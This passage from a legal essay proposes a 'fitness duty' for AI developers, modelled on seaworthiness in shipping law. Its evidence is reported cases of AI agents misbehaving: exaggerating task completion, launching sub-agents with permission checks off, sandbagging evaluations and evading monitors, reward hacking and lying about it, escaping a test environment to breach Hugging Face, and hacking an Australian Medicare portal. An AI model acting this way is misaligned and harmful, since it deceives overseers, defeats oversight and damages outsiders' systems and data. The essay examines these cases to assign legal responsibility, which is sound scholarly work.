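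The example is realistic. When Anthropic compared Mythos 5.1 with skilled human researchers, it found that the model often exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims, although it was less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Monitoring also caught very rare cases in which the model had started other AI agents with their permission checks switched off, and those agents resemble subcontractors that nobody at the developer chose.

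Since an AI system cannot commit a legal wrong, one possibility is to hold developers liable for their own decisions. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) describes two such claims, negligent hiring and negligent supervision. A developer would be liable under these claims if it used a tester with a known history of skipping checks or never looked at the tester's work, but the developer in the example would not be.

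Supervision may also work less well with AI systems than with people. Kolt (2026) argues that incentives, monitoring and enforcement might not be effective when agents make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. When bad work is harder to catch, victims can less often prove that the developer should have caught it.

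A court could instead treat the AI system like an employee. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) sets out this argument for deployers, who would then bear the system's whole share of the blame. Companies could not use a system's autonomy as an excuse, and they would have less reason to replace staff with AI. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that replaces its human testers with AI.

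Vicarious liability would force a court to decide whether the machine itself was negligent. Ramakrishnan shows how strange that inquiry could become. A user asks a model whether a poisonous mushroom is edible, and the model says yes because a database supplied by its developer lists it as edible. The court would have to ask whether the model should have trusted its developer. If that trust was reasonable, the developer would not be vicariously liable for its own bad database. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a legal fiction for tracing culpability in AI systems without making the system itself a legal person.

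A duty defined by the work does not require this fiction. Under Lord Radcliffe's approach in *The Muncaster Castle*, the work matters, not the status of whoever does it. Because forty permissions went untested, a court can find that the testing fell short without deciding whether the AI system had a state of mind. It can apply the same approach to any agents the system started, as the House of Lords did to subcontractors.

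Ramakrishnan gives an example that supports this approach, although he uses it to argue for ordinary negligence over product liability. A developer uses human reviewers and software to monitor its models for misuse. The monitoring misses a case of misuse, and nobody can tell whether a reviewer or the software was at fault. He argues that the court should not need to find out. However, his test is always whether the developer itself took reasonable care, and the fitness duty goes further than that.

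#### A worker or a tool?

An opponent could reply that the AI tester is only a tool. Suppose the fitter in *The Muncaster Castle* had carefully tightened every nut with a wrench that gave false readings because of a hidden factory fault. The nuts would still have been loose, but nobody working for the carrier would have been careless, and the carrier could probably have proved due diligence. On this view, if a faulty wrench does not make the carrier liable, a faulty AI tester should not make the developer liable. American aviation policy gives the objection some support. Kierans and colleagues note that the Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap treats AI as a tool rather than an autonomous entity.

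The best reply is that an AI tester, unlike a wrench, decides what to test and reports that the job is finished. The law treats a human tester's work as careless when the tester makes those decisions badly, and a developer should not escape liability by handing them to software. A program that runs a fixed list of checks and records the results is closer to a wrench.

Courts would have to draw that line case by case, and some systems will be hard to classify. The step also extends the shipping rule, because somebody had been careless in *The Muncaster Castle*, whereas perhaps nobody was in the AI example. A judge could reasonably say that this amounts to strict liability. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce took the view that careful use of an AI system is no defence, but it was addressing only non-delegable duties that courts already recognise.

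### What standard would apply to the machine's work?

The developer's liability would differ from strict liability only if AI work could sometimes miss a fault and still count as careful. A court would therefore need a standard for careful AI work. Under one proposed statistical standard, an AI system is negligent if it makes more errors than people who do the same job with reasonable care.

Ramakrishnan's first objection is that if nearly all doctors rely on the same diagnostic model, comparing the model with doctors mostly means comparing it with itself. The second is that general-purpose systems do jobs for which no sensible comparison exists, such as running every device in a house. The second objection is weaker for pre-release testing, since checking permissions is a fairly well-defined job. The first will become more serious as developers leave more of their testing to AI.

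An average also doesn't show whether a particular job was done carefully. A surgeon with an excellent record is still liable for one careless operation. Similarly, an AI tester's low error rate should not excuse it for skipping checks it was told to make.

The wording suggested earlier for the fitness duty compares the work with that of a careful human tester. That comparison is enough to decide the case of the 40 missing checks, but it is less helpful for work on a scale that people cannot match. Anthropic generated tens of thousands of transcripts in its targeted evaluations of Mythos 5.1, and no human team would have read them all closely. If an AI reviewer missed a warning that appeared in only one transcript, a court could hardly ask what a person reading all of them would have noticed.

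A better standard would be the work of a careful testing team using the methods and tools reasonably available at the time, including AI. This standard would rise as the tools improved, as it does for ships. If an ordinary AI reviewer could have found the warning, a developer could not defend itself by saying a person would have missed it. But if the tester ran every check such a team would have run and interpreted the results sensibly, the developer would not be liable for a fault that remained hidden.

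Following common practice would not prove that a developer had taken reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 American case in which a tugboat's lack of a working radio receiver was a breach of the duty of care, although tugboats commonly had none. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. If every developer accepted its AI testers' reports without comparing the number of checks completed with the number ordered, a court could still find the practice careless, because the comparison takes so little effort.

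*Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" that would judge agents by features a court can look for, such as a gate that asks the user for confirmation, rather than by comparison with a person. The standard is for the agents that developers release, but one of its requirements would also suit an AI tester. Long-running agents would need logs that can show when they drifted from the task they were given.

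Such logs would help a careful developer as well as a victim. The *Fjord Wind*'s owners offered no such evidence from their engine builder, but an AI tester can record every command it runs. The tester's explanations are less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than an earlier model to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. A court should therefore give more weight to a record of which permissions the system opened than to its account of why it considered the job complete.

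## Could a court decide whether an AI agent was fit for release?

A ship is usually unseaworthy if a prudent owner who knew of the defect would have had it fixed before sailing. A court could similarly ask whether a careful developer who knew of a defect in an AI agent would have released the agent for the use in question without fixing it.

Suppose an agent for office administration sometimes ignores its access permissions. A careful developer who knew this would not release it to delete old files. If instead the agent occasionally gives a folder a clumsy name, a careful developer might release it and correct the fault later. The permissions fault might not matter much if the agent can only read files.

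As with ships, whether anyone should have found the defect is a separate question, which the court reaches only if the agent was unfit.

The test needs some adjustment, because a defect in an agent is often a tendency. A nut is either tight or loose, but an agent might overstep its permissions in one job out of 2,000. No developer can promise an agent that never makes mistakes, so the court has to ask whether a careful developer would have accepted that rate for that use. One failure in 2,000 may be tolerable if it delays a user by a minute, but not if it wipes out a company's accounts.

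A developer may also know about a tendency but be unable to remove it. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law has "no purchase" on such failures, because a court cannot name a precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the agent anyway can be careless. The comparison with ships supports him, since a prudent owner who cannot repair a hull keeps the ship in port or sends it on an easier voyage. A developer could similarly hold the agent back, restrict it to reading files, or require a person to approve every deletion.

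### Known voyages and open-ended jobs

A carrier knows the route, the season and the cargo before the ship sails, so a court can ask whether the ship was fit for that voyage. The developer of a general-purpose agent knows much less about what the agent will do, because an accountant, a hospital and a games studio may all use the same release. Ramakrishnan contrasts narrow models, which might drive a car or diagnose diseases but not both, with the foundation models behind today's agents.

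This also makes testing harder. *AI Malpractice* (Choi, 2024) describes a common test in which developers hold back part of their data, often between 20% and 50%, and measure how well the trained model handles these unseen examples. The result is a useful prediction only if the examples are independent of the training data and represent the real world. Choi considers AI models more orderly to test than conventional software because they behave like smooth mathematical functions, which lets testers infer something about untested cases from the tested cases around them.

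That argument works well for a tool that reads medical scans, because a hospital can collect a representative set of scans. It is weaker for an agent that accepts almost any office job, since there is no obvious collection of jobs to sample from. An agent also works over many steps, and a small difference at the start can lead to a very different result.

It would help testers and the court if the developer stated the agent's range of uses. The international code for autonomous ships already uses an "operational envelope" in this way. For an office agent, the developer could list the systems it may work in, the actions it may take without approval, and what it does when a job falls outside those limits. A judge could then ask whether the tests covered the listed uses and whether the agent stopped where it should.

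Developers would be tempted to define the range narrowly while selling the agent for uses outside it. A court should therefore read the list together with the advertising, default settings and uses the developer knows about. If the list excludes deleting records but the advertisements show the agent clearing an archive, the court should treat deletion as an intended use. A very broad description such as "general office work" would be little help, so the court would have to look at the jobs customers ordinarily give the agent.

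### How often agents cheat

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a comparison of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks by finding shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the job properly, which researchers call reward hacking.

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that each model faced 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, which resembles the case of the stranger's lost records, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

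The table gives the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The figures for Claude, Grok and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
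| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These figures could help a victim show what was achievable. If one developer's agent cheats in about 1% of runs, a competitor whose agent cheats in half will struggle to argue that nothing better was possible. But the court would have to compare similar products, because a developer may sell several models at different prices and for different purposes. Google's models, for example, range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

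The figures could also show what a developer knew, but only from the time they became available. A table from December 2026 does not prove that a developer knew about the problem when it released a model months earlier. The victim would have to show that the developer had similar results of its own, or that a careful developer would have run similar tests.

An average score is weak evidence of an agent's fitness for a particular job. An agent could average 0.8% by cheating in 20% of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If that scenario involved shared storage, the agent might be unfit to clear out an archive despite having the best score in the table. A court would need the result for the scenario closest to the job the deployer gave the agent.

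More importantly, the rate measures how the agent behaves, not how careful its developer was. A developer might skip an important test and be lucky, or run every reasonable test and still miss a rare fault. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on minor tasks is a warning about more serious ones. That would give a developer good reason to investigate a high rate before release, and failing to investigate would be better evidence of carelessness than the rate itself.

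### How far to trust a test

Test results can vary greatly with the method. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes a study in which the security firm Dreadnode gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without an instruction not to cheat, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% honestly, so cheating accounted for 37.1% of the passes. An earlier audit found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, and another found it in 3.4% of successful runs. These audits did not all count the same thing, but the rates differ enough that a court should ask how the testers arrived at any rate a party relies on.

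The Dreadnode study also tested instructions as an easy precaution. The strictest instructions reduced the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four of the models cheated more with them. A careful developer would probably try such instructions and then check that they worked on its own model.

A perfect test score cannot rule out rare failures. In Anthropic's prompt injection tests, no attack succeeded in the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If those requests had been a random sample, the true attack success rate could still have been as high as 0.8% at the conventional 95% confidence level, which is 8,000 successful attacks in a million attempts. The true rate may be much lower.

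Test results are also reliable only if a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do, as GPT-6 Astra could when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. Asking the model is not a reliable check either. According to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that all five models it tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it.

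A court should therefore give more weight to bad test results than to good ones. If an agent deletes protected files during a realistic test, that is strong evidence of unfitness, whether or not the agent knew it was being tested. If it behaves well, the developer should also have to show that the test resembled real work, or produce records of the agent behaving equally well on real jobs.

### Should the industry set its own standard?

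If an agent was unfit, the court has to judge the work that went into it. Common practice does not normally settle whether someone took reasonable care. In malpractice cases against doctors and lawyers, however, courts generally ask whether the defendant departed from the customs of the profession, and they accept methods used by a respectable minority.

Choi would reserve this customary standard for occupations that depend on subjective judgement, carry a high risk of bad outcomes and provide an essential service. In 2024 he thought AI was not yet essential, and he expected experts to agree on methods more easily than in conventional software. He therefore favoured strict liability for the time being. Later, courts could use the malpractice standard for matters of judgement and ordinary reasonable care where experts agree.

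Choi (2024) is more favourable to the customary standard in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, an essay for Lawfare. He suggests that it may suit AI better because practices are changing so quickly. Experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court, and obviously unacceptable practices would still lead to liability.

The choice of standard makes no difference to the skipped permissions test, because no respectable school of testing allows a check to be marked as passed without being run. The choice matters more when a court must decide how many scenarios a developer should have tested, or what failure rate the developer could accept. On those questions, the customary standard would let a handful of competing companies decide how much care they owe to strangers. Ordinary reasonable care is the better standard, with the industry's customs as evidence of what is practical.

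Choi also points out that reasonable care depends on the skills a job normally calls for. A court might compare someone who designs models with a person who has a doctorate in machine learning, and someone who cleans training data with a high school or college graduate. For the fitness duty, the court should base the standard on the skill the work required. Otherwise a developer could lower the standard by giving difficult work to cheap, unqualified contractors.

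### Checking for safety features

The "Reasonable Agent Standard" in *Acting with AI* requires four features of an agent:

- It asks for confirmation before any high-risk action.
- It shows how certain it is and where its information comes from.
- It checks during long jobs that it is still doing what the user wanted.
- It keeps records that nobody can secretly alter.

High-risk actions include those that are irreversible or affect other people. An agent that deletes a stranger's records without asking would therefore fail the standard, whatever its benchmark score. A judge can check for a confirmation step much more easily than interpret a failure rate.

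However, a feature can be present but not work. If a fault makes the agent treat the stranger's files as the user's own, it may not recognise the deletion as high-risk and may never ask for approval. Users who receive hundreds of approval requests a day may also approve them without reading. *Acting with AI* partly deals with this problem, since switching on an autonomous mode does not count as permission for every serious action. A court could treat the four features as a minimum, so that a missing one would be strong evidence that the agent was unfit, but an agent with all four could still be unfit.

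### Does a failure speak for itself?

Some claims may end before anyone examines the developer's work. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects developers to argue that nobody could have foreseen the particular way an agent failed. In some American states, including New York, judges look closely at foreseeability when deciding whether the defendant owed a duty at all. A judge who accepts the developer's argument can dismiss the case before it reaches a jury.

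Abungu would have these courts treat personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable in general. A jury would still decide whether the developer was careless and whether the particular injury was too remote. In one example, a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly gives a heart patient low priority and the patient dies. The family would not have to show at the outset that the developer could have predicted that exact error.

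Abungu justifies this by arguing that agents are unpredictable because developers choose performance over transparency. That is slightly overstated, since nobody may know how to build an equally capable agent that is fully predictable. But developers do choose to release agents they cannot fully predict, and that is enough reason not to let unpredictability block a claim. The proposal covers only personal injury, so it would not help the stranger who lost his records. It also leaves open how much care a developer must take.

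A developer that releases an agent now can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen it taking unauthorised actions, because other agents have reportedly already done so. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a UK evaluation found agents taking unauthorised actions online. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents left a controlled test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

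Ramakrishnan would help victims at a later stage, when they must show that the developer was careless. American courts already let a jury infer negligence from some accidents under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur*, "the thing speaks for itself". One version requires the defendant to have had exclusive control of whatever caused the harm, which fits AI agents badly. Another requires only that such accidents ordinarily happen because someone in the defendant's position was negligent.

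Ramakrishnan would adapt the second version into a malfunction doctrine for AI. If an agent did something that would be seriously unlawful if a person did it, or violated a clear expectation of safety, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could find for the victim but would not have to, and the developer could present evidence that it had been careful.

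He argues that victims need this help partly because they may struggle to find expert witnesses. Former employees of AI companies founded many of the leading independent testing organisations, and some of these founders probably still own shares in those companies. The testers also depend on the companies for access to the companies' models.

The doctrine's weakness is that a failure is good evidence of carelessness only if careful developers seldom have such failures. Suppose that one developer in five is careless and that all developers supply the same number of agents. If careless developers' agents destroy protected files 100 times as often as careful developers' agents, they cause about 96% of these losses. If they do so only twice as often, they cause about 33%, and a loss alone would not make it more likely than not that the developer was careless.

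Nobody has measured this ratio. Gray Swan's results show that models differ enormously, but they don't show that careless work explains the differences. Juries should therefore hear how often comparable agents fail in the same way. The doctrine is most convincing for the serious failures Ramakrishnan has in mind, such as an agent that encourages a user to commit suicide.

### Who should have to prove care?

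The malfunction doctrine has two versions. Ramakrishnan mainly defends the weaker one, in which the victim still has to persuade the jury that the developer was negligent. In the stronger version, the developer loses unless it proves that it was not negligent.

The Hague Rules are closer to the stronger version, and the fitness duty could work the same way. The victim would have to prove that the agent was unfit for an intended use and that its unfitness caused the harm. The developer would then have to prove that the work to make it fit, including work by contractors and AI systems, met the standard of reasonable care.

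This arrangement puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the test results, the contracts and usually the logs, while the stranger may know only that his files are gone. Abungu cites American cases where courts shifted the burden because the defendant's conduct had made the claimant's case hard to prove.

*Acting with AI* makes the more limited proposal that, if logs are missing or selective, a court could draw an adverse inference or shift the burden to whoever controlled them. This would encourage good records, but it would not help a victim when the logs are complete but run to millions of lines that no outsider can interpret.

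Even the developer may be unable to explain why its agent failed, and it should not lose for that reason alone. As in the *Fjord Wind* case, proof of a proper search should be enough. The developer could show that it had tested the agent on the jobs in its stated range, followed up warning signs and found nothing that a careful team would have corrected. If the agent had already failed in the same way, the court should expect a more thorough investigation and might also expect the developer to block that use until it understood the problem.

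The main objection is that a reversed burden could become strict liability in practice. After an accident, it is easy to think of a test that would have caught the fault, and a jury may doubt that a developer who can't explain the failure was careful. Judges could limit this risk by reminding juries that the developer only has to show reasonable care, not perfect testing. They could also reverse the burden only for failures within the agent's intended uses, where the developer had the best chance to test it.

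### The breach of the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

The agent's task was to research medical spending. On the morning of 19 June, it tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. It was an internal agent without the safeguards that OpenAI's public models usually have.

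OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. It said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted any data.

The fitness duty as worded would not apply, because OpenAI had not released this agent. But an internal agent that can act on the internet can harm outsiders much as a released one can, so a court could reasonably ask a similar question about what a careful developer would have done. A careful developer who knew that the agent might break into a government system would almost certainly not have given it this task with internet access and without the usual safeguards. The difficulty of judging open-ended work hardly arises here, because researching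 public spending is an ordinary and fairly narrow job.

The earlier attempt at the Institute strengthens the case for unfitness because it suggests the agent's behaviour was not a single accident. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, provides possible further evidence, reporting that the incident may have compromised three other government systems. According to Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, the Australian government announced that the agent went beyond publicly available information, which OpenAI could hardly dispute. A person who did the same would probably have committed a crime, so the facts fit Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine well.

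A court would then examine the work of those who set the task, chose the safeguards, gave the agent internet access and monitored what it did. Quicker monitoring might have stopped the agent after its first failed attempt, though the delay in telling Australia did not cause the breach. If an outside firm had carelessly set up the agent's working environment, a duty modelled on the fitness duty would make OpenAI liable for that too. The portal's security weakness might reduce any compensation if Services Australia had been careless about it, but it would not excuse OpenAI.

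The public accounts cover who told whom in much more detail than how OpenAI prepared the agent. They don't make clear what limits its instructions contained, why it lacked the usual safeguards, whether earlier tests had shown the same tendency, or whether a contractor or another AI system helped set up the run. Australia would ordinarily have to establish enough of these facts to prove carelessness, but if the burden of proof were reversed, OpenAI would have to supply them or risk losing.

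Even then, Australia might not recover its costs. Ramakrishnan discusses a model that repeatedly enters a database without damaging it, forcing the owner to spend heavily on understanding the threat and protecting itself. He says that American tort law does not currently compensate the owner, and that a court would have to base a new duty on the federal law against computer crime. An Australian court would apply its own law, but it would also have to decide whether the cost of investigating a breach counts as recoverable damage.

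OpenAI discovered this breach by reviewing its own records. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of liability can discourage developers from looking for such incidents and disclosing them. Among other remedies, he suggests that legislatures impose extra damages on developers that cause harm and fail to investigate or disclose it. A court could also treat a prompt and thorough review as evidence of care, while still holding the developer responsible for what the review revealed.

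## When would the duty start and stop?

The fitness duty as worded covers work done before release, and release is a less definite event for an agent than departure is for a ship. A developer may use an agent in its own offices for months, offer it to a few customers, then to everyone, and later replace the model behind it overnight without telling anyone. The law could handle this in three ways:

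- A first-release duty would cover only the work done before the developer first offers the agent to customers.
- A renewed duty would apply again each time the developer makes a material update.
- A continuous duty would last for as long as the agent is in use.

Ordinary negligence law would apply throughout, so a developer that ignores a dangerous fault it knows about risks liability under any of these designs. But outside the period of the fitness duty, a victim could not hold the developer liable for a contractor's carelessness.

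### A duty that ends at departure

Under the Hague Rules, the duty to make the ship seaworthy ends when the ship sails. The UK Supreme Court recounts that when the negotiators discussed a longer duty in 1921, the shipowners' representative, Sir Norman Hill, objected with the example of a pilot who carelessly runs a ship onto the rocks. A ship with a hole in it is no longer seaworthy, so a duty lasting the whole voyage would make the carrier pay for a mistake that the navigation exception was supposed to excuse. The chairman agreed.

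Hill's argument depends on that exception, and AI developers have nothing like it. The carrier's lack of control at sea is a better reason for a fixed moment. A developer similarly cannot repair downloaded copies of an agent, but it can change a hosted agent at any time.

Ending the duty at a fixed moment would make a court's job easier, since there would be only one version of the agent and one set of tests to examine. But a developer could exploit this by releasing an agent that only reads files and adding the power to delete them a month later, after the duty had ended.

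### A duty that starts again

The older common law of shipping offers a model for a duty that renews at each stage. Girvin explains that when the goods come on board, the ship must be fit to receive them and to withstand the ordinary dangers of loading, but need not yet be fit for the voyage. There is no continuing promise that the ship will stay fit during loading, but once loading is over, it must be fit for the next stage, usually the voyage.

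Staged releases could work in the same way. An agent that handles copied files in a closed test environment needs little preparation. Before the developer gives it internet access, it must be fit to operate there without breaking into other people's systems, even if no customer has used it. A staged duty could therefore have covered the OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal, if the law counted contact with outside systems as a new stage.

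Deciding which updates are material is harder. A workable rule is that an update is material if a careful developer would rerun any safety test before releasing it. A new model, a new tool or a change to the default permissions would count, but a new icon would not. The size of the change is a poor guide, since a single changed default setting made Gray Swan mislabel some of its test runs.

After each update, the developer could rerun only the tests that the change could affect, as a careful team does. It would also need to record which version did which job, so that investigators could tell which update to examine after an accident.

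### The Rotterdam Rules

The Rotterdam Rules, a United Nations convention signed in September 2009, would extend the carrier's seaworthiness duty through the entire voyage. *Enhancing of Carriers Liabilities in the Rotterdam Rules* explains that article 14 makes this change and that the Rules also remove the exception for negligent crews. The two changes belong together because Hill's objection no longer applies once the exception is removed.

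The carrier would still not have to guarantee that the ship stays sound, because under article 17 of the Rotterdam Rules it avoids liability if it proves that the cause of the loss was not its fault or the fault of anyone it answers for.

The convention needs 20 ratifications to enter into force, and the Wikipedia article *Rotterdam Rules* lists five: Benin, Cameroon, the Republic of the Congo, Spain and Togo. UNCITRAL (2026), the UN's commission on international trade law, still listed it as not in force on 21 August 2026, almost 17 years after the signing. This is only weak evidence against a continuous duty, because a state may have stayed out for reasons unrelated to article 14. The convention makes other changes too, such as covering journeys that are partly by land.

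Tan, who argues that Singapore should not adopt Article 14, objects that the duty lasts "during the voyage" but the Rules do not say when a voyage ends. Tan also worries about the cost to a carrier hired for a single voyage. Such a carrier pays for almost everything itself and would now have to pay for upkeep along the way, whereas a shipowner that hires out its ship for a period has a secure income throughout.

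Both objections apply to agents. A hosted agent stops when the developer switches it off, but a downloaded one may run for decades. A continuous duty would therefore need an end date, which the developer could announce with fair notice. As for cost, the developer earns money from a subscription for as long as the duty lasts but earns nothing from a free download.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

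Britain has already chosen continuous responsibility for one kind of AI system. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, the government authorises a vehicle to drive itself if it can do so safely and legally in specified places and circumstances. Each authorised vehicle must always have a named "authorised self-driving entity", which has general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle "continues to satisfy the self-driving test". If the government suspects that a vehicle no longer satisfies the test, it can suspend the authorisation while it investigates.

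The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence on how to apply the Act, describes this as a responsibility for the vehicle's whole lifetime. The entity must have enough money throughout to update the software, including its security. The department has not decided how to treat the updates, and asks when a software change should require a new authorisation.

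The Act separates responsibility for the vehicle from responsibility for a journey. If nobody on board is in charge, a licensed operator must detect and deal with problems along the way. One company may hold both roles. This resembles the division between a developer, which makes an agent fit, and a deployer, which runs it. Because the regulator enforces these responsibilities, mainly with notices, fines and suspensions, the Act is a better model for how long a developer's responsibility should last than for who should compensate a victim.

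Most of the Act is not yet in operation. The rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, but Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reported in July that much of the rest still needed secondary legislation. By then the government had not responded to the evidence it collected. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act Implementation Programme* aims to implement the Act in 2027, and the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* expects the authorisation scheme in the second half of 2027.

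There is still little experience to learn from. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reported in September that nobody was using the new permits. London's first robotaxis, which the British company Wayve runs with Uber, have ordinary private hire licences that require a human driver. In October, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) noted that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe.

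### Late discoveries, unsafe settings and misuse

Suppose a developer releases an agent in March and in May discovers a dangerous fault that no careful test could have revealed at release. The developer has met a first-release duty. Under a renewed duty, it must deal with the fault in its next material update, because a careful developer would not knowingly release the fault again. If it never updates the agent, it doesn't have to do anything. Under a continuous duty, it must repair the fault, block the affected use or warn deployers within a reasonable time, and it is responsible for any contractor that handles the problem carelessly.

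A developer may instead know about the fault in March and plan to repair it later. In *The Iristo* (1943), an American court held that a ship with uncorrected charts was seaworthy because the corrections were on board and the crew could make them in time. The UK Supreme Court found this decision understandable by the standards of the day, because a defect the crew can easily fix in time, such as an open porthole within reach, does not make a ship unseaworthy. A developer could therefore release an agent with a faulty deletion tool if the tool stays off until it is repaired, but not if the agent can delete files in March and the repair is only promised for May.

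Unsafe settings are mainly the deployer's responsibility. Under all three designs, a deployer that gives an office agent access to every folder and turns off approval for deletions answers for its own carelessness. The developer answers only for failing to prepare for settings it should have expected. It has to guess at these before the first release, but by the first update it may know that a third of deployers turn off approvals because the agent asks for them too often. A careful developer would then make the agent ask only about serious actions. Under a continuous duty, a developer that hosts the agent and can see a dangerous setting might have to warn the deployer or block the setting without waiting for an update.

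Deliberate misuse is similar. If a user tricks an agent into wiping a competitor's files, the user is the main wrongdoer, and the developer only has to take care to guard against tricks it should expect. Under a first-release duty, the developer's safeguards are judged by the tricks known at release, and under a renewed duty, by those known at the latest update. A continuous duty requires the developer to respond when someone publishes a new trick that works.

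Part 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act, *Criminal Liability for Vehicle Use*, protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for how the car drives itself. The Department for Transport explains that this protection does not apply if the person deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the car drives itself outside its authorised places or circumstances. Similarly, a user who deliberately removes an agent's safeguards should normally be responsible for the result, but the developer should share the blame if it carelessly made the safeguards easy to remove.

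### Is a bad decision a navigation error?

Suppose an agent clearing out an archive finds a folder with no listed owner, decides it is abandoned and deletes it. The developer could compare this to a ship master's bad decision at sea, for which the Hague Rules excuse the carrier.

The comparison between an agent and a ship's master is weak. A master uses his own judgement, and another master might have chosen differently. Copies of an agent share the same weights, so if the agent tends to treat unlabelled folders as abandoned, every copy had that tendency when the developer released it. The tendency therefore looks like a defect present at the start. The navigation exception was also part of a bargain with cargo owners, which a stranger who loses records never made. The Rotterdam Rules drop the exception, and the Automated Vehicles Act makes a named entity responsible for how the vehicle drives.

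One bad decision does not prove that the agent was unfit, and the court also has to decide what caused the loss. In *The CMA CGM Libra*, the UK Supreme Court blamed the defective passage plan as well as the master's navigation, because the plan had a decisive influence on his decision and careful navigation would not have revealed the danger in time.

A court could similarly ask whether an existing weakness decisively influenced an agent's decision, and whether a careful deployer could have noticed the danger and stopped it. If the deployer approved a list of planned deletions without reading it, the deployer's carelessness may be the main cause of the harm.

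Some bad decisions originate after release. If the deployer had labelled the folder "safe to delete" by mistake, the developer would not normally be liable under any of the designs. An agent may also keep notes from earlier jobs, and an error in them may gradually lead it to make bad decisions. A first-release duty covers this only if a careful developer would have tested the agent over a long period of use. A renewed duty applies the same standard to the tests for each update, and a continuous duty also requires the developer to watch for the problem.

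### One agent, two updates

The following example traces a hosted office agent from March to October. The victims are all strangers who lose records. The developer itself is careful throughout, so they have no claim against it under ordinary negligence law.

In March, a testing firm carelessly skips the check on shared folders, and the developer releases the agent. In April, the agent deletes a stranger's file from a shared folder.

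In May, a popular office program introduces a new file format. The agent misreads the dates in it and deletes current records as if they had expired. Nobody could have tested for this in March. The developer has hired a firm to read error reports, but the firm carelessly misses several about this fault, and a second stranger loses records.

In June, the first update repairs both faults and installs a faster model. A contractor marks the approval test as passed without running it. In July, the agent deletes a third stranger's records without asking for approval.

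In September, the second update repairs that fault too. Everyone involved is careful, but the update introduces a rare new fault that no reasonable test would have caught. In October, a fourth stranger loses records before anyone has reported the new fault.

| Loss | First-release duty | Renewed duty | Continuous duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| April: skipped test before release | Developer liable | Developer liable | Developer liable |
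| May: overlooked error reports | Not liable | Not liable | Developer liable |
| July: skipped test before the first update | Not liable | Developer liable | Developer liable |
| October: new fault despite careful work | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |

In both the April and July cases, a contractor skipped a test and the developer sent out a faulty agent, but under a first-release duty only the April victim can claim from the developer. The losses are so similar that this difference is a strong reason to reject a first-release duty for an agent that changes every few weeks.

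The May loss is a harder case. Reading error reports is part of keeping an agent fit, though not obviously part of making it fit for release. Only the developer sees reports from all of the agent's deployers.

### Would developers stop sending updates?

A duty that renews with each update might discourage repairs, because every update exposes the developer to new liability. Suppose a fault will cost strangers $1 million over the next year, and nobody was careless in missing it before release. A contractor can write an update that removes the fault, but with a 2% chance of a careless mistake that costs strangers $5 million. The expected cost of that mistake is $100,000, so the update saves strangers $900,000 on average.

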